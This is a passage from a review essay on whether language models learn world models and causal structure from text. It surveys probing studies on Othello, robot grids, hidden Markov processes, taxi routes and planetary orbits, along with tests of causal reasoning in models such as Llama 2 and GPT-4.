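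Koepke and colleagues also dropped the assumption that each picture has one caption. They used up to twelve generated pictures for each caption, or eleven generated captions for each picture, and the scores fell again. This is partly a fault of the measure, since a picture's nearest neighbours may now be other pictures with the same caption. Combining captions raises alignment, because one caption mentions what another leaves out. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) found that using ten captions for a video instead of one raised alignment by about 60%, and He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, found that averaging the vectors of several examples raised it too.

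How alignment changes with a language model's ability is the least settled part. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that alignment levelled off among recent ones when they measured ability by tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, but the rise partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced some of the levelling off to the short and often uninformative Wikipedia captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between alignment and general knowledge was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed, human-written descriptions of each picture. It was still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Alignment had no significant correlation with mathematical ability.

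Better captions also raised the scores. The best pairings of a text model with an image model scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same medium. Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their results don't conflict with the collapse in the larger collections. So far, better language models have agreed more with image models about broad categories, at least when the captions are good, but nobody has shown that they converge on finer distinctions.

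### Colours, notes and tastes

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared text-only models with human perception, using a colour space in which the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. They ranked pairs of 18 common colour words by similarity in each model and in the colour space, then measured how well the rankings agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.26 for the best layer of BERT, when it processed the words in sentences from the web, and 0.17 for the best set of PMI scores. Larger versions of BERT did better than smaller ones. Words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colour space less well. Huh and colleagues later obtained a similar arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together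 in small photographs.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds or tastes are. These are the correlations with human judgements for the best model in each case:

| What the models compared | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
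| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colours | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because the ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.46.

The models were given written specifications of the stimuli, with three human ratings as examples. Colours were specified by codes that give the amounts of red, green and blue. Similar colours tend to have similar codes, so a model could do fairly well by comparing the numbers. Comparing numbers doesn't explain why the models, like Western listeners, rated notes exactly an octave apart as especially similar. Books on music do explain octaves, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves when Marjieh and colleagues asked for its reasons. GPT-4 had also learned from images, but these probably don't explain its advantage over the other models, because that advantage was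 about as large for pitch and taste as for colours.

Text seems to carry less information about the body. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models could learn how people rate words for emotion largely from language, but did noticeably worse on ratings for the senses and movement. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4's ratings of how strongly words relate to each sense were close to people's, but differed from them more than people's ratings differed from one another. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people and 21 models listed for abstract concepts, and found a consistent gap between people and models in how they ground these concepts.

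### Pictures and text by the same people

These comparisons show that text reflects human perception, which is not quite the same as reflecting the world. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light blue and darker blue. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a set of colour codes in English and in Russian, it divided them differently in each language, roughly as speakers of that language do. Since the colours were the same both times, the difference came from the speakers.

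Human influence on the data may also partly explain why models of text and models of images agree. *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (2025) attributes the agreement to a shared reality, but adds that humans produce both kinds of data. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that text already contains the products of human perception, so a model can use them without perceiving anything itself.

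Two records confirm each other only if they are reasonably independent. A newspaper that reprints another's barometer reading doesn't confirm it. Photographers and guidebook writers both prefer the Eiffel Tower to the car parks of Paris, so an image model and a language model could associate the same things with Paris and share the same distortion. Wikipedia's pictures and captions are even less independent, since editors choose the pictures to go with the articles. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that measures of similarity can't determine what a model represents, and that researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared reality.

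Shared authors can't explain all of the agreement, though. DINOv2, the image model in most of these tests, learned by comparing different crops of the same photograph, without captions. It could separate dogs from buses only by how they look, which photographers don't control. But dogs and buses also have different names. The two kinds of model agree best on broad categories like these, so most of the results fit either explanation.

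Records that nobody composed would separate the two better. For example, one model could learn from photographs that a fixed camera takes of a harbour every minute, and another from the harbour's automatic log of wind, tide and pressure. If both models grouped the same hours together, the choices of photographers and writers could not explain the agreement.

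## Models trained on sequences from small worlds that are fully known

A harbour's automatic log would be free of the choices that writers make, but nobody knows the complete state of a harbour. Some researchers therefore write the rules of a small world, such as a board game or a robot on a grid, and record what happens in it as a sequence of tokens. They train a network only to predict the next token. Because they know the state of the world at every step, they can check what the network learned against it.

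These experiments directly test the argument from prediction. Networks often recover a hidden state that never appears in their training data. But some networks predict almost perfectly and still have a badly wrong model of the world that generated the sequences.

### Three tests of a world model

A world model is an internal representation that corresponds to the structure of some domain and that the system uses in its predictions. Researchers look for one with three kinds of test, each harder to pass than the one before:

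1. Decoding: a probe trained on the network's activations can read off the state of the world.
2. Editing: when researchers alter the activations so that the probe reads a different state, the network's predictions change to suit that state.
3. Transfer: the network stays coherent on tasks that its training did not include.

The philosopher Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that decoding is not enough because correspondences are easy to find. If the neurons in a brain differed slightly in colour, their shades would probably match the arrangement of something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's shade. Williams therefore asks whether later processing depends on the internal structure (causal sensitivity) and whether the system succeeds because that structure matches the thing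 in question (success relevance). Distances within a frog's neural activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if the neural distances affected what the frog did, the match with the asteroids would not explain how it catches flies.

When a language model's internal structure matches the world, there is a more serious rival explanation. For example, the arrangement of colour words inside a model resembles both the arrangement of real colours and the statistics of colour words. The model might be using only the match with the statistics, which would make the match with real colours a side effect. Williams proposes altering a model's activations so that they fit either the world or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves its answers more. This test needs cases where the world and the statistics differ. For example, Canberra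 is the capital of Australia, but people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often.

He describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers pushed a model's activations for a city away from the city's true coordinates, and the model became worse at naming the city's country. They did not try the same thing with word statistics, so the comparison was incomplete. Small worlds make such comparisons easier because researchers can put the network in situations that no training sequence contains.

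### Othello

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Players take turns placing a disc to trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, such as "C5", and not the colours of the discs, which may each change many times. To know which moves are legal, a reader has to use the earlier moves to work out which squares are occupied and by which colour.

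Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on the records of 20 million games of random legal moves. They told it nothing about the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check that it had not memorised the games, they trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

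Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares at best, compared with at least 25% when applied to an untrained network. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, so the network seemed to store the board in some complicated form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. It was correct for 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% when discs were classified by colour. The network represents the board relative to the player about to move, so black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A probe can therefore fail even when the information is there, because the researcher has guessed the wrong format.

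Both groups also changed the network's activations partway through its calculation so that the probe read one square differently, then compared the network's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in repeated small steps, while Nanda and colleagues just added a vector. The table gives the average number of mistakes, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed.

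| Change to the board | Without editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Disc flipped (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Disc flipped, board that no legal game can reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Disc flipped by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc erased by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These results are good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. The boards that no game can reach are especially strong evidence, because the network can't be predicting from what usually followed similar sequences of moves. Its predictions were still right for the board that the researchers had put into its representation, which meets both of Williams's conditions.

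The finding holds for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and the features were very similar across models.

### Many small rules

Passing the editing test does not show how the network works out the board, or whether it always needs to. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the whole board could first be read correctly and at which layer the legal moves were first right. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the legal moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board. By then the board is filling up and a greater share of the empty squares are legal, so the network may be using shortcuts. But editing the board still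 worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 mistakes, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

An interim report from 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, proposes that the model computes even the board state using many separate rules, each covering a small area. One rule is roughly that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors.

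The report also looked at how the network picks legal moves. Any of 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. For about three-quarters of these patterns, the report found a neuron in the later layers that almost perfectly detected the pattern or a small group of patterns including it. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which helps the network because nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves.

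A reader replied that a neat algorithm could look like this. A program that checks for legal moves runs a long series of local checks, and if they all ran at once, nobody would see the loop that organised them. Another reader pointed out that the obvious way to work out the board is to go through the game move by move, which can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel.

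These replies are persuasive about the word "heuristics", because a set of local rules that gives the right board in nearly every new game is still a way of recovering the board. The important question is where the rules fail, and the report suggests that the network's rare illegal moves may come from positions its rules handle badly.

### Separating the model from the probe

Researchers train a probe by giving it the right answers, so the probe itself may learn the rules of the world. If a network stored only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could compute the correct board by replaying them, even though the network had never computed it.

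Jin and Rinard (2024) found a way to separate the two in *Latent Causal Probing*. They used a world they had introduced a year earlier, in which a robot moves around an eight-by-eight grid. The robot follows programs made of five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text gives the starting grid, the final grid and then a program of six to ten commands that turns the first into the second. The texts never show the grids in between. After training on a million examples, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new pairs of grids.

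The researchers drew the experiment as a causal graph. The robot's rules affect the probe's score through the text that trained the language model, the answers that trained the probe, and the answers used to grade it. Only the first of these effects shows what the language model learned. To isolate it, the researchers imagined a world in which the commands had exchanged meanings, so that "turn right" might turn the robot left, and trained a second probe to report where the robot would be under those rules.

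If the language model had only stored the commands, both probes would have the same information to work with and should do about equally well. But the most powerful probe got about 51% of the true answers right and scored about 15 percentage points lower under the swapped rules. That difference must come from the language model, because neither set of rules is harder than the other. Jin and Rinard prove that when the two sets are equally hard, it is enough to retrain the probe, without training another language model from scratch.

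The correction also reversed one of their comparisons. The training texts give the robot's position after six to ten commands, where the programs end, but never after one to five commands or after eleven or more. The probe's raw score was higher for these unseen positions, at about 58%, but only about 7 points of that came from the language model, less than for the positions given in the texts.

The unseen positions are a small case of the recoverability problem. Jin and Rinard describe rival rules in which "put marker" sends the robot to a random square, and "turn right" then brings it back, puts down the marker and turns the robot. A program that uses the two commands in that order starts and ends with the same grids under either set of rules. From that program alone, nobody could tell which rules were true. The network nevertheless represented the robot's unseen positions better under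 the ordinary rules than under the swapped ones, so something in its training favoured applying the same rules to cases that the text left open.

This control would be difficult to apply to English because it requires specifying what the text would have been if the world had worked differently. That is easy for a robot's commands but not for most of what people write about. Jin and Rinard give the example of a world in which "dog" is an adverb.

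### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves in an Othello game determine the board exactly. More often, the observed sequence leaves the state uncertain, and the best predictor then needs a probability for each possible state. These probabilities differ from the causal structure of the process, as a small example shows.

A factory keeps a daily log of a pump, which is either sound or cracked. Each day, a sound pump has an even chance of cracking, and the log entry is "fine" whether it cracks or not. A cracked pump has an even chance each day of breaking down. If it breaks down, the entry is "breakdown" and an engineer replaces the pump overnight. Otherwise, the entry is "fine". This is a hidden Markov process, meaning that what happens each day depends only on the pump's state the day before, and the reader sees the log but not the state.

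Right after a breakdown, the new pump is certain to be sound. After one "fine", the chance that it has cracked is 1/2. On the next day there are four equally likely possibilities: a sound pump stays sound, a sound pump cracks, a cracked pump survives, or a cracked pump breaks down. A second "fine" rules out the breakdown, and the pump is cracked in two of the three remaining cases.

| "Fine" entries since the last breakdown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
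|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pump is cracked | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 9/10 |
| Chance that the next entry is "breakdown" | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 9/20 |

The causal graph of the pump has two states, sound and cracked, with an arrow in each direction between them. The best predictor of the log has infinitely many states, each a probability that the pump is cracked given the log so far. This probability rises from 0 to 1/2 to 2/3 and so on with each "fine" entry, and returns to 0 at each breakdown. The "fine" entries raise the probability but do not cause the pump to crack.

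In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained networks contain this second kind of structure. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from hidden Markov processes. When a process has three hidden states, the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to them can be plotted as points in a triangle. For one process, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Using a linear probe, the researchers found the same fractal in the network's activations, although the process has only three states.

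Another of their processes produces two random bits, then a third that depends on whether those two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. The network's last layer did not distinguish all the ideal observer's beliefs, but its layers taken together did. So a network trained only to predict the next token can represent information that becomes useful later.

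This is some of the clearest evidence that training produces what the theory of prediction implies it should. But the network represents an observer's uncertainty about the process, and different processes can produce the same uncertainty. A second factory could have pumps that never crack but wear out with age, so that their chance of breaking down rises from 0 to 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. Its log would be statistically identical to the first factory's. A network trained on that log would learn the same thing, and a probe could read the "chance of a crack" from the network even though the second factory has no cracks. An engineer who mended every crack each evening would prevent all the breakdowns in the first factory and none in the second.

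### Taxi routes and an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could recover the street map of Manhattan from taxi routes alone. They represented the map as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "east" and "north". They used three kinds of route: the shortest routes, the shortest routes after random changes to allow for traffic, and random routes.

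All three networks did extremely well by the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was possible, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips. A linear probe also identified the taxi's current intersection over 90% of the time.

Predicting a valid next step can require very little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping a record of the board. To find out whether a network distinguishes between positions, researchers have to test it more than one move ahead.

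Their main test compares two rides that reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, so any series of turns possible after one ride must be possible after the other. A network fails if it accepts a continuation after one ride and rejects it after the other. A second test checks whether the network distinguishes situations that allow different continuations. A perfect score on each test is 1.

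| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same situation treated alike | Differences noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not be followed without it. The maps still contained streets labelled northwest that headed east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross the others. To test whether occasional mistakes by a network with a good map could explain this, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

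The faulty maps mattered when taxis had to leave their planned route. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the possible turn it rated least likely. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid trips from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 66%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 6%. The share fell far less for the network trained on random routes.

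Part of this failure comes from the training data, because a collection of shortest routes never shows what to do after a wrong turn. The collection with traffic had routes of nearly the same kind and was about ten times as large, but the network trained on it was no better at treating the same situation the same way.

Othello shows a similar contrast. Li and colleagues had also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, in which people were playing to win. Vafa and colleagues tested it alongside the one trained on random games:

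| | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Same board treated alike | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Differences noticed | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games when 10% of moves are replaced by the least likely legal move | 1% | 99% |

There were also nearly 180 times as many random games as expert games, so variety can't be the whole explanation, though it is plausibly part of it. A random move doesn't depend on anyone's plans, so a record of random moves resembles a randomised experiment on the board. Expert games hardly ever include the moves experts avoid, so they hardly ever show the consequences of those moves. This fits Pietsch's view that a model needs varied text to learn what makes a difference, and it suggests that the reason for the variety matters too.

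### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun. Newton's law also covers cases that a description of existing orbits does not, such as what would happen if something pushed a planet off course.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits makes the same advance. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were very accurate, with an R² above 0.9999.

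They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, and gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. It predicted the remaining forces badly, although a network that had already learned the law of gravity should need very few examples. In a larger test, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions of the strength of the force. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. None resembled Newton's law, and one was cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is a mass. A simple method that worked from the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

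That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which no network could work out from the positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training examples. The network also failed their test on our own solar system, where they avoided the problem by rescaling each planet's forces to depend only on its distance and direction from the sun.

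The same study also tested networks on Othello by having them label boards rather than continue games. The researchers gave boards arbitrary labels of 0 or 1, trained each network on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether its labels for new examples depended only on the board. The transformer trained on Othello did no better than an untrained one. But when it had to learn a natural property of the board, such as which colour had more discs, its training on Othello raised its accuracy from 75% to 96%, so it clearly contained a great deal of information about the board.

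The explanation may be that a network can predict the next token well while tracking only part of the board. Networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it drew still had the right set of legal moves. A transformer can reread the whole list of moves at every turn, so it may need to work out only as much of the board as it needs to predict the next move.

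*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) traces the failure with orbits to the design of the network. The 2025 study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate token, so neighbouring intervals began training with unrelated vectors. The network had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly. When a linear probe read the coordinates off the token vectors, the R² was 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. With distances this inaccurate, the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

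In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of this internal map depends on the number of intervals and the amount of data. By their formula, twice as many intervals require about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality. They avoided this problem by giving the network ordinary numbers instead of intervals, and by adding noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

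That produced a network that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. To get forces, they also had to limit how far back it could look. A falling stone shows why this helps. Taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared, the stone has fallen 5 metres after one second and 20 after two. If it kept going at the same speed, it would have fallen 35 metres after three seconds, but it has really fallen 45. The missing 10 metres are due to gravity:

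next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

To predict the next position in an orbit, a network given only the last few positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. A network given the whole orbit can instead continue the curve without calculating a force. Liu and colleagues report that only the network given the last few positions formed representations of Newtonian forces.

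This is good evidence that transformers can learn physical laws from sequences. But the researchers already knew which law they were looking for and that it depends only on the recent past. Their simulated world was also simpler, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. The orbits contained enough information about acceleration, but ordinary training did not extract it, because ellipses and forces predict the same positions and so using forces does not lower the loss.

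### How human text differs

A record of an Othello game includes every move, in order and without mistakes. It lacks the reporting bias of human text, so success in Othello shows that next-token training can recover a hidden state from a complete record, but not that ordinary text is complete enough for this.

How people choose their actions matters as well as how they report them. Doctors give medicines to the patients they expect to benefit, and drivers avoid streets they know are blocked. In this respect, human text is more like the championship games and shortest routes than the random games and routes. It includes some reports of randomised trials and accidents, but they are a small part of it.

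Text has some advantages over these sequences. Textbooks state Newton's law outright, while the sequences of orbits contain only coordinates. A network's failure to find the law in coordinates therefore doesn't show that a chatbot lacks it. Vafa and colleagues ran a small trial with three 2025 chatbots, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor, though newer models may do better. All three models had surely been trained on many texts that state Newton's law, so the trial tested whether they would recognise when to use it.

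Omissions would cause more trouble than any of these experiments allowed for. If an Othello record leaves out one move, a board reconstructed from it can have several discs in the wrong colour, and those discs affect which others change colour later. A newspaper column about a game would mention perhaps five striking moves out of sixty. A network trained on such columns would have to infer the missing moves as well as the board, and many games would fit the same five moves.

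## Tests of causal knowledge and causal inference in language models

The networks trained on board games and taxi routes had only records of what happened. Ordinary text also contains explanations, and researchers have tested what language models learn from them by asking questions about causes. A correct answer can come from quite different abilities, as these questions show:

| Ability | Example |
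|---|---|
| Repeating a causal fact | Does tapping a barometer change the weather? |
| Inferring a cause from described data | Here are the readings and the weather on 1,000 days, on some of which someone moved the needle at random. Does the needle affect the weather? |
| Predicting the result of a new intervention | Someone seals a barometer in a rigid, airtight box. Will it still fall before the next storm? |

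Many people have written that tapping the glass does no good, so a model can answer the question about tapping by repeating what they wrote. The question about the 1,000 days includes the evidence, so someone who knew statistics but nothing about weather could answer it. The answer to the question about the box is no, because the pressure inside stays the same whatever happens outside. Working that out requires knowing that a barometer responds to the air around it.

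A correct answer about the box would be the best evidence that a model had recovered causal structure from text, provided that its training text implied the answer without stating it. For real barometers, it is hard to show that the text doesn't state the answer, because nobody can check trillions of words for every possible phrasing.

### Sentences about causes

Someone could learn that air is colder at higher altitudes by analysing measurements from many places or by reading Wikipedia. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models can learn such facts only by reading them. It conjectures that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the answer.

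According to Zečević and colleagues, the sentence "altitude affects temperature" and the right answer to "Does altitude affect temperature?" are correlated because both reflect the same physical fact. A model can learn this correlation as it learns any other. They call this a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, which rules out learning causes from observations without causal assumptions. The loophole exists because the model's observations are sentences, some of which state those assumptions.

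Their example is the real correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head, which presumably exists because wealth increases both. A table of these figures can't show whether making a country eat more chocolate would win it more prizes, but a reader can learn the answer from a text that explains the role of wealth.

To prove their conjecture, Zečević and colleagues would have to identify what produced the causal statements in the training data, and show that repeating those statements is the best way to lower the loss. They consider both close to impossible, so they only tested how well models answer causal questions. GPT-3 and two other models answered erratically. For example, GPT-3 could give very different causes when the researchers reworded a question.

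One of their own results fits the conjecture badly. They told models that one made-up thing caused another, using names such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and asked what followed. GPT-4 answered all six of these questions correctly, although its training text very probably did not contain the answers. It therefore did more than repeat its training text, but it recovered nothing about the world, because the questions supplied the causal links.

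Repeating what others have written isn't a defect in itself, since most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never analysed a medical study. Zečević and colleagues define a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, wherever it got the fact. They still object that this is knowing without understanding, and that a model trained on many sources will also learn false statements, which it can't check against measurements. This worry is fair, because a model that only repeats what it has read will repeat the false claim that wet hair causes colds if most writers make it.

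Under the recoverability claim, though, sentences about causes count as part of the text. A model that learns from Wikipedia that altitude affects temperature has recovered one arrow of the causal graph. Whether it can recover much more depends on whether it can combine such facts to answer questions that no writer has answered.

### When order passes for cause

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues tested this with invented events in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024). They drew a causal graph of 100 events, named "event1" to "event100", and generated 40,000 short texts that described how the events were related without stating what caused what. Some gave the order of events, some gave their locations, and some described what would have happened otherwise. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 36,000 of these texts and compared the probabilities it gave to statements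 such as "event3 causes event8" and "event8 causes event3".

In one experiment, the training texts always named the earlier event first, as in "event3 preceded event8". In another, they always named the later event first, as in "event8 followed event3". The two sentences contain the same information. The table shows how often the smallest Llama 2 chose the true cause, depending on the wording of the test:

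| Training texts | "event3 causes event8" | "event8 is caused by event3" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier event first | 93% | 2% |
| Later event first | 0% | 100% |

The model had learned only which name came first. After training on "event3 preceded event8", it preferred "event3 causes event8" to the reverse. But when the options used "is caused by", it preferred "event3 is caused by event8", which means the opposite. Versions of Llama 2 up to ten times larger had the same problem.

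The scoring may exaggerate this failure. Joshi and colleagues used only the probability of the final event number, to avoid comparing sentences of different lengths. Training on "event3 preceded event8" makes "8" more likely after "event3", and some of that effect may remain regardless of the words between them.

The habit was easy to weaken. Putting the names in the other order in just 10% of the training sentences made the model rely on it much less. With the order fully mixed, the smallest model got these results:

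| Training text | What a reader can conclude | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| event3 happened before event8 | event8 did not cause event3 | 76.9% | 50% |
| event3 and event8 happened in different places | Neither caused the other | 84.5% | 33% |
| Without event3, event8 would not have happened | event3 caused event8 | 28.7% | 33% |
| Without event3, event8 would still have happened | event3 did not cause event8 | 53.5% | 50% |

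Llama 2 could use time and place to rule causes out but couldn't use the sentences that came closest to stating a cause. Larger models did better on the "would still have happened" sentences, but none beat chance on the "would not have happened" ones.

When event3 came before event8, the models also inferred more often than chance that event3 had caused event8, which the texts did not support. This mistake is known as the post hoc fallacy. People make it too, for example when they take a tablet for a cold, recover and credit the tablet. The larger models made it more often than the smaller ones.

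Joshi and colleagues could correct the fallacy by adding explicit statements about some pairs, such as "event6 does not cause event8". For pairs without such a statement, the model then chose "no causal relation" more often than a cause. Those pairs were causes and effects, but their order in time couldn't show this. The model had become less likely to infer a cause from order in time, which is an improvement, but it still didn't identify the causes.

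This experiment tests more directly than most whether causal information can be recovered from text, because the training text implied the answers without stating them. A person could have worked out the causes from the "would not have happened" sentences, but Llama 2 did not. This counts against the premise that training extracts whatever the text contains, at least for a 2023 model and a modest amount of extra training. Labels like event3 also remove most of the background knowledge that normally helps, such as what a reader knows about water when told that a valley flooded after a dam broke.

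### Learning to experiment from records

Text can also describe how to find causes. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether someone could become a scientist just by reading about past experiments, and then carry out new ones successfully.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a world of five variables, A to E, linked by a new causal graph in each episode. An expert program set each variable in turn and recorded what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the best action. The researchers trained a network to imitate these records without letting it act.

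In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to change E. The network tried setting each variable, found the new link from D to E and came close to the highest possible score. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating the action that had produced the highest E. But it had to be able to intervene during the test, because observing the variables was not enough.

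The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Google DeepMind trained only to predict text. The prompt described objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. A hidden rule rewarded picking the object that was unique in one of these features. Chinchilla could choose an object to alter, for example by giving it a unique shape, and then learn whether picking it earned the reward. In the prompt's four worked examples, the rewarded feature was always one of two, say colour or shape, and in the test it was the third, texture. Chinchilla could find the new feature, but only when the worked examples included explanations or reasoning.

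Lampinen and colleagues offer these results as a reply to the objection that language models can only repeat causal statements. Experimental data are still experimental when one reads them in a paper, and the internet contains many reports of experiments, including people's accounts of how they fixed faulty programs. This is a good argument against treating the causal hierarchy theorem as decisive, and it fits Pietsch's view that varied text can substitute for experiments.

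The conditions were favourable, though. The expert tried every relevant variable whatever the circumstances, so its records resembled the random Othello games more than the championship ones. The causal graphs were small and had no loops. For Chinchilla, the researchers selected worked examples that produced good results on the two familiar features, and the model only had to choose from a list of actions. The model found the hidden feature from the results in its prompt, so its training text had supplied a general ability to interpret experiments rather than the answer to this one.

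In another experiment, they trained networks on cases in which the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the choices alone could not show which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of these features. When the unique features later belonged to different objects, networks trained on explanations about shape usually chose the object with the unique shape, while those trained on explanations about colour or texture followed those features instead. The explanations provided information that was missing from the record of events, as a letter about moving the barometer's needle can.

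### Essential and common properties

"Planes have wings" and "planes have passengers" are both generally true, but wings are part of what it is to be a plane, while passengers depend on how people use planes. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, asked 84 people to rate the truth of such statements from −3 to 3. Adding "because they are airplanes" lowered the rating only from 2.9 to 2.6 for wings, but from 1.8 to 0.6 for passengers. Some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn this distinction by association, because "tigers are striped" and "cars have radios" have the same grammatical form.

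Hu and colleagues' study, first presented in 2024, tested whether language models make the distinction for 208 statements. To check that the models did more than notice that essential properties are usually more common, the researchers controlled for people's estimates of how common each property was. With this control, the distinction almost disappeared in six older models, including BERT and GPT-2. It was barely detectable in GPT-3.5 but clear in GPT-4. Correlations with people's judgements of individual things also rose, from 0.21–0.28 in the BERT-type models to 0.49 in GPT-3.5 and 0.61 in GPT-4.

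Hu and colleagues conclude that a system can learn sophisticated causal models of things and their properties from language alone. GPT-4's results are weak evidence for this, because its training also included images and human feedback. They also used different methods for different models, scoring the older ones by the similarity of word vectors but asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings directly.

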